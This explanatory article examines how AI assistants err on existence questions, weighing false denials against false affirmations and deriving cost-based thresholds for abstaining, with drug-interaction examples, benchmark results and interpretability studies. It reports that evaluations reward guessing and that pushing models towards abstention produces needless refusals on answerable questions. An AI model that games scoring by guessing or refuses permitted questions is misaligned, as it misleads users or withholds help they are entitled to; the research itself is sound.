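# False Denials and False Affirmations by AI Assistants: Their Costs in Different Domains and When to Abstain

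## False denials, false affirmations and abstentions

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Many of the questions people ask them are existence questions, which are about whether something exists or happened. For example, a person might ask whether a court has ever ruled a certain way, whether a program has a security flaw, or whether anyone has published a trial of a treatment. An assistant can answer wrongly by denying something real or by affirming something that isn't real. These two mistakes often do very different amounts of harm to the person who relies on the answer.

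### One question and its outcomes

A user might ask an AI assistant, "Do these two drugs interact?" Two drugs interact when, for example, one changes how the body processes the other, or when their effects add up. The drugs either interact or they don't, and the assistant can say yes, say no, or abstain.

| | The drugs interact | The drugs do not interact |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant says yes** | Correct | False affirmation |
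| **Assistant says no** | False denial | Correct |
| **Assistant gives no verdict** | Abstention: the user has no warning, but knows the question is open | Abstention: the user may spend time checking for nothing |

A false denial says that a real thing does not exist or did not happen. A false affirmation says that a thing exists or happened when it does not or did not. Invention is one form of false affirmation, and it can occur without a yes-or-no question, as when an assistant volunteers a court case that was never decided. An assistant also makes a false affirmation when it accepts a false assumption in a question. For example, "Why do these drugs interact?" assumes that they do. If they don't, an assistant that explains the mechanism has falsely affirmed the interaction. The right reply is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* calls a corrective answer, one that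 denies what the question presupposes.

Abstention means giving no verdict on whether something exists. "I don't know" is an abstention, and so is "I found nothing, which does not settle it". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider category, expressed uncertainty, which also includes low-confidence guesses such as "I am not sure but maybe". The narrower category is more useful for existence questions because a hedged guess still favours one answer. If two drugs interact, a user who takes them together after being told "probably not" is not much better off than one who was told "no".

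The table also depends on "interact" having one settled meaning. The Medical Letter's *Drug Interactions*, a reference tool for prescribers, notes that an interaction predicted from laboratory results may not be detected in patients, or may make no clinical difference. Denying such an interaction is false to someone who counts every predicted interaction, but not to someone who counts only those that matter to patients. Anyone scoring the answers therefore has to define "interact" before calling a denial false.

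### What "hallucination" covers

People usually call an assistant's factual errors "hallucinations", and the usual examples are made-up facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements" and describes a chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for one researcher's dissertation. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that three assistants, when asked what "PGGB" stands for, made up three different expansions.

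OpenAI's definition covers false denials as well as inventions. If an assistant states flatly that "these two drugs do not interact" when they do, the statement is plausible and false. It also fits the definition in *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, which requires output that "appears credible but is factually incorrect" or departs from the source material. Kim and colleagues argue for a stricter definition, confident incorrectness, and the statement fits that too. False denials are therefore hallucinations under all three definitions, but they rarely appear among the examples. Researchers may also be moving towards terms that fit them less well. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication", which hardly describes the denial of a real thing.

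An audit by the same authors found that only 35% of papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences defined it as a confident or plausible error. A published hallucination rate may therefore combine fabrications, false denials and honest admissions of ignorance.

*Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, counts both errors as hallucinations but separates them. In its example of an omission, a person in the picture is holding a spoon, but the model answers "no" when asked whether there is one. In its example of a fabrication, the picture shows a toilet and the model reports a sink. The study also tests an established remedy that compares a model's outputs on the original image and on a distorted copy. On a small model, the remedy reduced omissions but increased fabrications, a change that a combined error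 rate could have recorded as an improvement.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) has a similar case in text. The researchers paired invented things with real ones of the same type, such as minerals or rivers, and measured the probability that a model gave to each being real. After one kind of training, the average gap between the real and invented things fell from 0.938 to 0.620, while the model's confidence in the real ones stayed at about 0.95. This implies that the model now gave invented things roughly a one-in-three chance of being real. A test that used only real things would have missed this damage.

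### Omissions that amount to a denial

An assistant can also deny something without mentioning it. Suppose the user asks which drugs interact with a new prescription, and the assistant lists five when there are six. Whether it has denied the sixth depends on whether it presents the list as complete.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an example from the philosophy of language. Asked who is coming to dinner, someone who replies "Paul is coming" leaves room for other guests, while someone who replies "Only Paul and Nina are coming" rules them out. One influential theory, by Groenendijk and Stokhof, ties the meaning of such a question to its exhaustive answer, which names everybody who is coming and excludes everybody else. A user who reads the list of five drugs as exhaustive will conclude that the sixth is safe.

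An implied denial leaves a real thing out of an answer that the user has reason to take as complete. "Here are the drugs to avoid" implies that other drugs need not be avoided, while "Examples include these five" implies nothing about a sixth. The Medical Letter warns that a search on a single drug may not give a complete list of its interactions, so an omission from its lists is not an implied denial, at least for people who read the warning. Answers that don't indicate whether they are complete are harder to classify. In those cases, an omission is an implied denial if the user asked for a full check, but not if they asked for an example.

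Implied denials are hard to detect because the answer gives no sign of them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, contrasts a fabricated citation, which a reader can look up, with a missed authority: "Nothing in the output points to what is absent". Experts who assessed AI answers about research papers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) also worried that users who had not read a paper closely would not know when an answer had ignored an important part of it.

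### Three replies that users hear as "no"

"It does not exist" is a denial, because it makes a claim about the world. Other replies only sound like denials. "I found nothing" reports the result of a search, and its strength as evidence depends on how good the search was. "I don't know" describes only the speaker's knowledge. A worried person who asks whether two drugs interact may take any of these replies to mean that the combination is safe.

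Drug-interaction checkers had this problem long before chatbots did. The Medical Letter's tool shows "No Interactions Found" for any pair of drugs without a listing, even if its staff has never evaluated one of them. The accompanying text cautions that unlisted pairs may still interact. Pharmaceutical Press (2021), in *Interactions for combination drugs*, warned users that its checkers had wrongly reported no interaction results for combination products such as co-codamol. Until the publisher fixed the fault, users could not tell from the screen whether there were really no results.

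Other checkers separate the categories. The Liverpool Drug Interactions Group's *Interaction Report* (2026), for people who take HIV medicines, uses green for "no clinically significant interaction" and grey for "no clear data". Even a separate label for missing data can cover two situations. Plumb's explains in *What does "No data" mean in the drug interaction checker classifications?* that the label in its veterinary tool means either that its team has not yet evaluated the pair of drugs or that no data exist. Another reference might have the answer in the first case but not in the second.

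People do the same thing in prose. In *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, an essay on evidence-based medicine, the physician Braithwaite (2020) objects to the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" because it can mean that research has proved a treatment useless, that the research is inconclusive, or that the benefits and risks are close. He points out that there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces deaths, since nobody has run the trial. He counted 3,055 uses of the phrase in MEDLINE, a database of medical literature. His suggested replacements include "this has been proven to have no benefit" and "scientific evidence is inconclusive, and we don't know what is best".

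In database research, the closed-world assumption treats anything missing from a database as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, note that the closed-world assumption suits a company's list of its own employees, but most databases built from the web need the open-world one. A system that makes the closed-world assumption may answer "no" to "Does Harvard have a physics department?" because nobody entered the department. A system that strictly follows the open-world assumption, with only positive facts to go on, can never answer "no" to any question.

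An assistant can deny a claim because a record is missing if it knows the records are complete. If a database holds 218 winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and a reliable source puts the total at 218, then a physicist who is not on the list did not win. An empty search alone does not justify that conclusion. Positive evidence of the opposite can also support a denial. *LLMpedia* (2026) used an AI judge to check claims against collected evidence. Its instructions required a verdict of "insufficient" if the evidence did not mention something, and allowed "refuted" only if a statement contradicted the claim. According to the paper, a naive judge without this rule treats missing evidence as refutation and inflates the count of false claims.

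### Counting the two errors

How much evidence an empty search provides depends on a few quantities that are easiest to see in a table of counts. The figures below are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. A tool checks 1,000 pairs of drugs, 50 of which interact, and answers yes or no for every pair.

| | Tool says yes | Tool says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair interacts** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
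| **Pair does not interact** | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the thing asked about exists, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of real things that the tool finds, here 15 of 50, or 30%. Specificity is the share of absent things that the tool reports as absent, here 935 of 950, or about 98%.

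The tool gives the right answer for 15 + 935 = 950 pairs, or 95% of them, but it misses 35 of the 50 real interactions. Its accuracy is still high because real interactions are rare in this set, so the 935 correct "no" answers account for most of the score. A tool that answered "no" to every pair would also be right 95% of the time, with a recall of zero.

Of the 970 pairs in the "no" column, 35 interact, or 3.6%. The chance was 5% before the user asked, so the tool's definite-sounding answer barely changed it. If a better tool with the same specificity found 45 of the 50 interactions, it would miss 5, and its 940 negative answers would be wrong about 0.5% of the time. Both tools could display "no interactions found", but the remaining risk would be about seven times as high with the first.

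Computing recall requires knowing how many real things there are, a practical difficulty that the table doesn't show. Lawyers who use software to sort a fixed set of documents can find out because, as *From Process to Evidence* puts it, the population is closed. But nobody has a full list of the interactions between all the drugs in use, so researchers have to measure recall against some reference list, and any interaction missing from that list isn't counted.

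The table also assumes that the tool always answers. When it can abstain, accuracy alone is an even poorer guide. OpenAI published results for two of its models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The second, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but o4-mini makes almost three times as many errors. Even these three categories don't separate false denials from false affirmations, since both would count as wrong.

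To abstain sensibly, an assistant needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the standard example from weather forecasting, in which it rains on 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, if an assistant puts the chance of an interaction at 30% for each of 100 pairs, about 30 of them should interact. But a tool that gave every pair in the table a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set and still be no help in telling one pair from another.

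### Why the two errors can differ in cost

Adding the table's 35 false denials and 15 false affirmations up to 50 errors treats them as equally bad, which they may not be. A patient wrongly told that two drugs don't interact may take both and come to harm, while one wrongly told that they do may give up a treatment that would have helped. Merative's *MDX Drug Interactions Policy*, which sets out how the health-data company selects its alerts, warns that too many false alarms tire clinicians, who may then miss the important alerts. The harm also varies with the subject. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. How confident an assistant should be before it says yes or no therefore depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on how likely the thing is to exist.

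## Why models confuse rare things with things that do not exist

### Answering from memory

A model that answers without searching has no list of real things to check. Training on text adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and whatever it retains about a drug or a court case is spread across them. When a user asks "Is this a real term?", the model computes a probability for each possible next word. Whether "Yes" or "No" is more probable depends largely on how the question compares with the training text.

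A model usually learns a name well if it appeared in thousands of training documents, but may learn almost nothing about one that appeared in three. It has no memory of an invented name as a whole, but the parts can be familiar. "Hemophilia lymphoma", a made-up disease, combines two common medical words. The name of a rare real disease can be hard to tell from an invented one because the model may recognize the words but have little or no memory of seeing them together.

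When a model fails to recognise a name, it is like a search that returns no results but would have found most well-known names and missed many rare ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that half the names users ask about are real. The model recognises 99% of the well-known real names and 20% of the rare ones, and it wrongly "recognises" 5% of the invented ones. An unrecognised name then has a 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.95), or 1%, chance of being real if the real names are all well known, and a 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or 46%, chance if they are all rare. Answering that the name does not exist is safe in the first case and wrong almost half the time in the second, yet the model's failure to recognise the name may be the same in both.

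### Facts seen exactly once

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a model will make things up after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Their proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a candidate answer valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability, and an error otherwise. The classifier is tested on a set that is half valid statements and half random errors. The model's error rate when generating text must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, with some corrections. A model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on some subject will therefore produce wrong ones.

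The paper's main example is birthdays, because nothing else about a person predicts the date. If a birthday is missing from the training text, the model can only guess. To estimate how much is missing, the paper uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If the training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further birthday questions would concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. If the model keeps answering at its usual rate, it will get nearly all of those wrong, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%. The 200 one-off birthdays indicate how many others are missing, but the model may answer those 200 correctly because it may have memorised them.

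The full bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that are one-offs, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, N is one billion and δ is zero, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, leaving about 19%. If N is only one million, the term in N alone subtracts almost 12 points.

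The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors, and test questions come from the same mix as the training questions.
- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it. "I don't know" also counts as valid.
- The bound is useful only if δ is small. This is a weaker condition than full calibration: the model's own output must exceed the classifier's probability cut-off about as often as the training text does.

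Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The theorem allows a model that makes no errors because it answers "I don't know" to everything, since its δ would be large. Later training can also bring errors below the bound. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because most tests reward guessing, and they propose open-rubric tests as a remedy.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose from about zero, roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, as the δ term would suggest.

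The theorem is less informative about existence questions than about dates. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so E is 1 and the second term is 2, which is always larger than s. The bound is then negative, so it doesn't exclude any error rate. The theorem helps explain why a model invents details about things it barely knows, but not how often it will deny that they exist. Rarity is also not the only cause of invention. Models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear many times in training text, but they have often invented references to publications, even though real references usually appear several times too. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

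### PhantomBench

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is the largest test of how models handle invented things. Jung and Gonen started from 17 collections of real terms and names, including medical, scientific and legal terms, events and creative works. They made terms by replacing half the words of a real term with words from other terms or with blends. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", using a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". They made names by attaching a specific phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

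This gave them 109,573 candidates. They searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared even once. After thinning out names with overused patterns, they had 36,901 terms and 25,510 names, or 62,411 in all. The researchers therefore assumed that these did not exist because they were absent from Dolma, which stops in 2023. When they had a model check a sample of 2,260 on the web, it flagged 4.6% as existing. Leaving those out did not change the findings.

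The basic questions were whether each thing exists, what it means, when it originated or happened, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer as an abstention or not, and every answer that wasn't an abstention counted as a hallucination. Four people labelled 120 of the answers as a check, and the model's labels agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other.

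PhantomBench's judge counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for context, pointed out a problem with the question, or answered a revised question instead. "No such thing exists" also counted, so a false denial of a real thing would be recorded as an abstention. PhantomBench can therefore measure false affirmations but cannot separate false denials from other abstentions.

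Even when models abstained, they sometimes gave false information about related things. Jung and Gonen found this in 11 of the 64 abstentions they inspected. One model was asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash". It replied that the crash was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. The researchers marked this collision as hallucinated.

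### Questions that take existence for granted

Jung and Gonen ran six small, widely used open models on the whole benchmark. On average, the models hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether a thing exists and 33.4% of questions about what it means. Gemma 3 12B did much worse than the others. Without it, the averages would be about 10% and 23%, so the rate for questions about meaning would still be roughly double.

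Larger and newer models showed the same gap, sometimes a much wider one. These are the hallucination rates of some of the models on a subset of 1,060 invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
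| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

"What does this term mean?" presupposes that the term exists, just as "Why do these drugs interact?" presupposes an interaction. The figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash imply that, for at least 35% of the terms, it supplied a meaning even though it did not affirm that the term existed when asked directly. Users who first ask whether a term exists should therefore avoid many invented meanings. PhantomBench does not show how often asking this first would produce a false denial of a rare real term.

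The presupposition is probably only part of the explanation. Asking when a term originated also presupposes that the term exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated far less on those questions than when asked directly whether a term exists. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer than one about a date or place.

Larger size and specialist training did not reliably reduce hallucination. On questions about what the invented terms mean, Llama's 70B model hallucinated 50.9% of the time, almost twice the rate of the 8B model. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, had a much lower hallucination rate on invented medical terms than its general counterpart (47% against 90%), but a medical version of Mistral had a higher rate than the original (76% against 67%), as did a legal version on legal terms (90% against 64%). Models also hallucinated somewhat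 more often when an invented term closely resembled the real term it was based on. The correlation was only 0.21, but it was positive in all seven models tested.

### Rare real things and the cost of caution

Jung and Gonen tested whether the results carry over to real things by asking eight models the same kinds of question about real terms and names. They called a thing rare if it appeared at most 15 times in Dolma and common if it appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented things had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare real things, but only 0.31 with those for common ones.

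The models also tended to word their replies about rare real things much like their replies about invented things. The researchers sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typing error. For a typical model, about 9% of the abstentions on invented things would have to change type to match the mix for rare real things, compared with about 43% to match the mix for common things.

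That similarity creates a trade-off. A model could give every name a familiarity score and answer only when the score is above a cut-off. If rare real names and invented names have overlapping scores, raising the cut-off would prevent some false affirmations but also stop the model from answering some questions about real things. PhantomBench shows signs of this trade-off. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most on invented things, and they also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

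However, the number of these abstentions on real things overstates the number of denials, because a large share of the replies about common things accepted that the thing existed but declined to give the particular detail. Many of these replies were probably reasonable, since not every scientific term has a place of discovery. Avoiding inventions does lead to more false denials, but PhantomBench gives no figure for how many a model makes for each invention it avoids.

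### Familiarity signals inside models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Gemma 2 models for the signals behind these answers. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, some of which have a recognisable meaning. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a thing as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In all four categories, some signals were active almost only for known things and others almost only for unknown ones.

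The "unknown" entities came from Wikidata, a public database, so they included real people and songs about which the model could recall nothing. The same "unknown" signal also responded to altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Because the signal tracks whether the model can recall facts about a thing, it is a poor guide to whether an obscure thing is real.

The researchers then changed the signals while the model was answering. Strengthening the "unknown" signal in Gemma 2 2B made it refuse to answer nearly every question in a test set about unfamiliar things, and even a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The "unknown" signal appears to work partly by making later parts of the model attend less to the name, which makes stored facts harder to retrieve. Ferrando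 and colleagues also asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it was sure it knew a given person or thing. Changing the signals shifted these answers too, but only slightly for unknown things, where the model already tended to answer "yes".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that leads the model to decline to answer is on by default, and signals for familiar things switch it off. Claude therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" signals, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess.

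The circuit can fail without interference if Claude recognises a person's name but has little other information about them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gave a famous paper that he didn't write. Recognising his name had partly suppressed the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper by him.

The opposite error could contribute to false denials. If the familiarity signal for a real thing is too weak, the default refusal stays on, and the model replies with something like "I can't find any record of this". That reply is still an abstention. Neither study shows a weak signal leading a model to state outright that something does not exist, so this explanation of false denials is more speculative than the explanation of inventions.

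### Later tests

A newer model, Gemma-4-12B, does refuse questions about real things when they are obscure. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), it consistently refused to answer about 28 of 42 obscure real athletes, compared with 24 of 42 invented ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones. A follow-up by the same researcher, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), found that the well-known athletes the model refused to discuss were mostly those with low internal familiarity. Adjusting a single familiarity signal could raise refusals on well-known people and places from 24% to 100%, or cut refusals on unknown ones from 73% to zero.

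Such a signal helps only if it affects the model's answers. In Bielik, a family of Polish models, internal activity separated familiar athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet of the models' 2,520 answers about athletes, many of whom were invented or unknown to the models, only two were refusals and one was hedged.

Brzezinka also found evidence that some models may represent rare things differently from invented ones. He trained simple classifiers to estimate familiarity from the models' internal activity, using 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. In Bielik-11B, the classifier scores rose steadily with popularity. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, the scores separated real names from invented ones but hardly varied with popularity. Those two models may hold information that would help tell a rare name from an invented one, even if their answers make little use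 of it.

Researchers disagree about how directly such information controls an answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, perfectly separated invented things from real ones using the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Ferrando and colleagues studied. But strengthening one of the signals that separated them made the model refuse less and invent more, and strengthening another changed nothing. The pattern of activity that detected invented things was nearly unrelated to the one that produced refusals. The two teams used different signals, and Ferrando and colleagues applied very strong changes, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. Ferrando and colleagues showed that a familiarity signal can control refusal, but not that it usually does.

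*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for the gap. The study tested ten models on questions with and without an answer, and measured whether each model favoured answering or abstaining just before its first word. Parts of the model that favour answering tended to act early, while parts that favour abstaining acted later and often failed to reverse the early preference. The models favoured answering about 27% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones. The questions were not specifically about existence, and the study counted a flat "No" as answering, unlike PhantomBench.

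The researchers found the same trade-off when they intervened. Moderately strengthening the parts that favour abstaining cut unsupported answers from 30% to 20% but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. Strengthening the parts that favour answering had roughly the opposite effect. A small classifier that used the signals from all these parts separately did better than either change, cutting needless abstentions to 13% and raising overall accuracy by 12 points. These figures imply that unsupported answers also fell, to about 25%. Both errors therefore come at least partly from how models use the information they already have.

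## How costs set the thresholds for yes, no and no verdict

How far to push an assistant towards abstaining depends on what each mistake costs. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, uses those costs to set two thresholds for the probability that the correct answer is "yes". Answering "no" has the lowest expected cost below the deny threshold, answering "yes" has the lowest above the affirm threshold, and abstaining has the lowest between them.

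### Deriving the two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the thing exists, D the cost of a false denial, A the cost of a false affirmation and c the cost of abstaining. Correct answers cost nothing. The costs can be in dollars, hours or points on a scale of harm, because only their ratios matter.

The expected cost of an answer is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability:

- Saying no is a mistake if the thing exists, so the expected cost is pD.
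- Saying yes is a mistake if it doesn't exist, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A.
- Abstaining costs c in both cases.

Let p be the probability that the correct answer is yes, and let D, A and c be the losses from a false denial, a false affirmation and an abstention. Saying no has a lower expected loss than abstaining when pD < c, or p < c/D. Saying yes has a lower expected loss than abstaining when (1 − p)A < c, or p > 1 − c/A. The assistant should abstain when c/D < p < 1 − c/A.

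There is a gap between the two thresholds only if c/D < 1 − c/A, or equivalently c < AD/(A + D). If abstaining costs more than that, the assistant should always answer, choosing between yes and no by comparing pD with (1 − p)A. These are equal at p = A/(A + D), so it should say yes above that point and no below it. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the same thresholds and the same limit on c, which Pietraszek had derived earlier.

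Suppose both errors cost 10 and abstaining costs 1. The deny threshold is then 10% and the affirm threshold is 90%. If a claim has a 30% probability of being true, the expected cost is 3 for saying no, 7 for saying yes and 1 for abstaining, so the assistant should abstain.

If the cost of a false denial, D, rises to 100, the deny threshold falls to 1%, but the affirm threshold stays at 90% because D does not appear in its formula. An assistant that can abstain therefore denies less often without affirming more often. One that could not abstain would have to move its single threshold from 50% to about 9%, and would then say yes to things with a 10% chance of existing.

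### When abstaining costs more if the thing is real

The derivation so far assumes that an abstention costs the same whether or not the thing exists, which is often unrealistic. If two drugs interact, a user who hears "I don't know" may take both. If they don't interact, the user may lose only the time it takes to call a pharmacist.

Let c₁ be the cost of abstaining when the thing is real and c₀ the cost when it isn't. The expected cost of abstaining is then pc₁ + (1 − p)c₀, and the same comparisons give new thresholds:

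- Deny when p < c₀/(c₀ + D − c₁).
- Affirm when p > (A − c₀)/(A − c₀ + c₁).

Abstention is worth having only if c₁/D + c₀/A < 1. The table shows some results.

| False affirmation (A) | False denial (D) | Abstaining, thing absent (c₀) | Abstaining, thing real (c₁) | Deny below | Affirm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 1% | 64% |
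| 10 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 1.2% | 31% |

Raising c₁, the cost of abstaining about a real thing, lowers the affirm threshold but has little effect on the deny threshold. Near the deny threshold, the thing is very unlikely to exist, so the extra cost rarely arises.

In the extreme case, the user treats every abstention as a "no" and takes both drugs. Abstaining then has the same cost as denying and serves no purpose, so the assistant is back to a single threshold at 9%. The wording of an abstention therefore matters somewhat in practice. If more users check after reading "I found nothing, which does not settle it" than after reading "I found nothing", the longer wording lowers c₁ and makes abstaining more useful.

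Hu also shows that very different costs can produce the same thresholds. Thresholds of 10% and 90% follow from A = D = 10 with abstentions costing 1, and also from A = 19, D = 11, c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 2. An observer therefore can't tell from an assistant's thresholds alone which error its developers thought was worse.

### Chow's reject option

Engineers first worked out the value of abstaining for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for abstaining, which is to give no verdict when the most probable answer is not probable enough. Chow treated every error as equally bad, as Hu notes, so on a yes-or-no question the rule gives symmetrical thresholds such as 10% and 90%.

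Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how rejections change with the cut-off. Suppose a machine answers only when its chance of error is below 10%. If raising the cut-off to 11% makes it answer 1,000 more cases, each has a 10% to 11% chance of being wrong, so the change adds about 105 errors. Adding up the errors from such steps gives the total without anyone checking an answer.

This works only if the machine's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tested the idea on remote-sensing images, reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

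### Pauker and Kassirer's testing thresholds

Pauker and Kassirer brought a similar rule to medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A physician should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, and treat without further tests if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the physician should order a test and use the result to decide whether to treat. The thresholds depend on the accuracy and risks of the test and on the benefits and harms of treatment.

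An assistant can search where a clinician would test, and the formulas in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) carry over directly. If the assistant says yes when the search finds something and no when it doesn't, the expected cost of searching is (1 − recall) × D when the thing is real and (1 − specificity) × A when it isn't. These are values of c₁ and c₀, so the formulas for unequal abstention costs apply.

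Two search tools might both have a specificity of 98%, while one has a recall of 90% and the other 30%. If a false affirmation costs 10 (A) and a false denial costs 100 (D), the better tool is worth using when the prior probability that the thing exists (p) is between about 0.2% and 50%, and the weaker one only when p is between about 0.7% and 12%. Above 12%, an empty result from the weaker tool still leaves a chance of more than 9% that the thing exists, so "yes" has a lower expected cost than "no" and the search can't change the answer.

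These ranges assume that searching has no cost and that the assistant must answer yes or no afterwards. As de Rooij and colleagues point out, a test that has a cost may not be worthwhile even inside its range. If the assistant can abstain after an empty search, abstaining is better than affirming something with a 10% chance of existing.

The model may also lead to too little testing. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, traces this to the assumption that every test has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. Many tests give graded results, and the best cutoff between positive and negative depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A search that returns near matches also gives graded results.

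### Elkan's cost tables

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers classifiers that must choose one of two labels. The classifier estimates the probability of each label, then uses a table of outcome costs to choose the label with the lower expected cost. If correct answers have zero cost, the single threshold is A/(A + D). Elkan's advice on filling in the table also applies when a system can abstain.

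Every cost should be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticised a published lending dataset in which refusing a customer who would have repaid cost 1 and refusing one who would have defaulted cost 0. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money in both cases, so the two entries should be equal. The lost profit should appear as a gain from lending to customers who repay.

The same mistake can make abstention look better than it is. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) tried seven sets of costs on a small neural network trained to diagnose diabetes. In one set, a missed case cost 50, a false alarm cost 25 and abstaining cost 12.5. With those figures, AD/(A + D) gives a limit of 16.7, which is above 12.5, so abstaining seems worthwhile. But abstaining also gave up the benefit of a correct diagnosis, which was 50 for a woman with diabetes and 25 for a healthy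 woman. Measured from a correct diagnosis, D is 100, A is 50, c₁ is 62.5 and c₀ is 37.5. The sum c₁/D + c₀/A is then 1.375, which is above 1, so abstaining is never worthwhile.

Abstaining was worthwhile in only three of the seven sets, the ones with the highest error costs. When a missed case had a cost of 400 and a false alarm a cost of 200, the network abstained on 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of the healthy women. The test set was small, so these rates are rough estimates.

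Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card payment example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. By the same reasoning, at the same probability that two drugs interact, an assistant could reasonably say they don't if the interaction would cause mild nausea, but should abstain if it could stop the heart.

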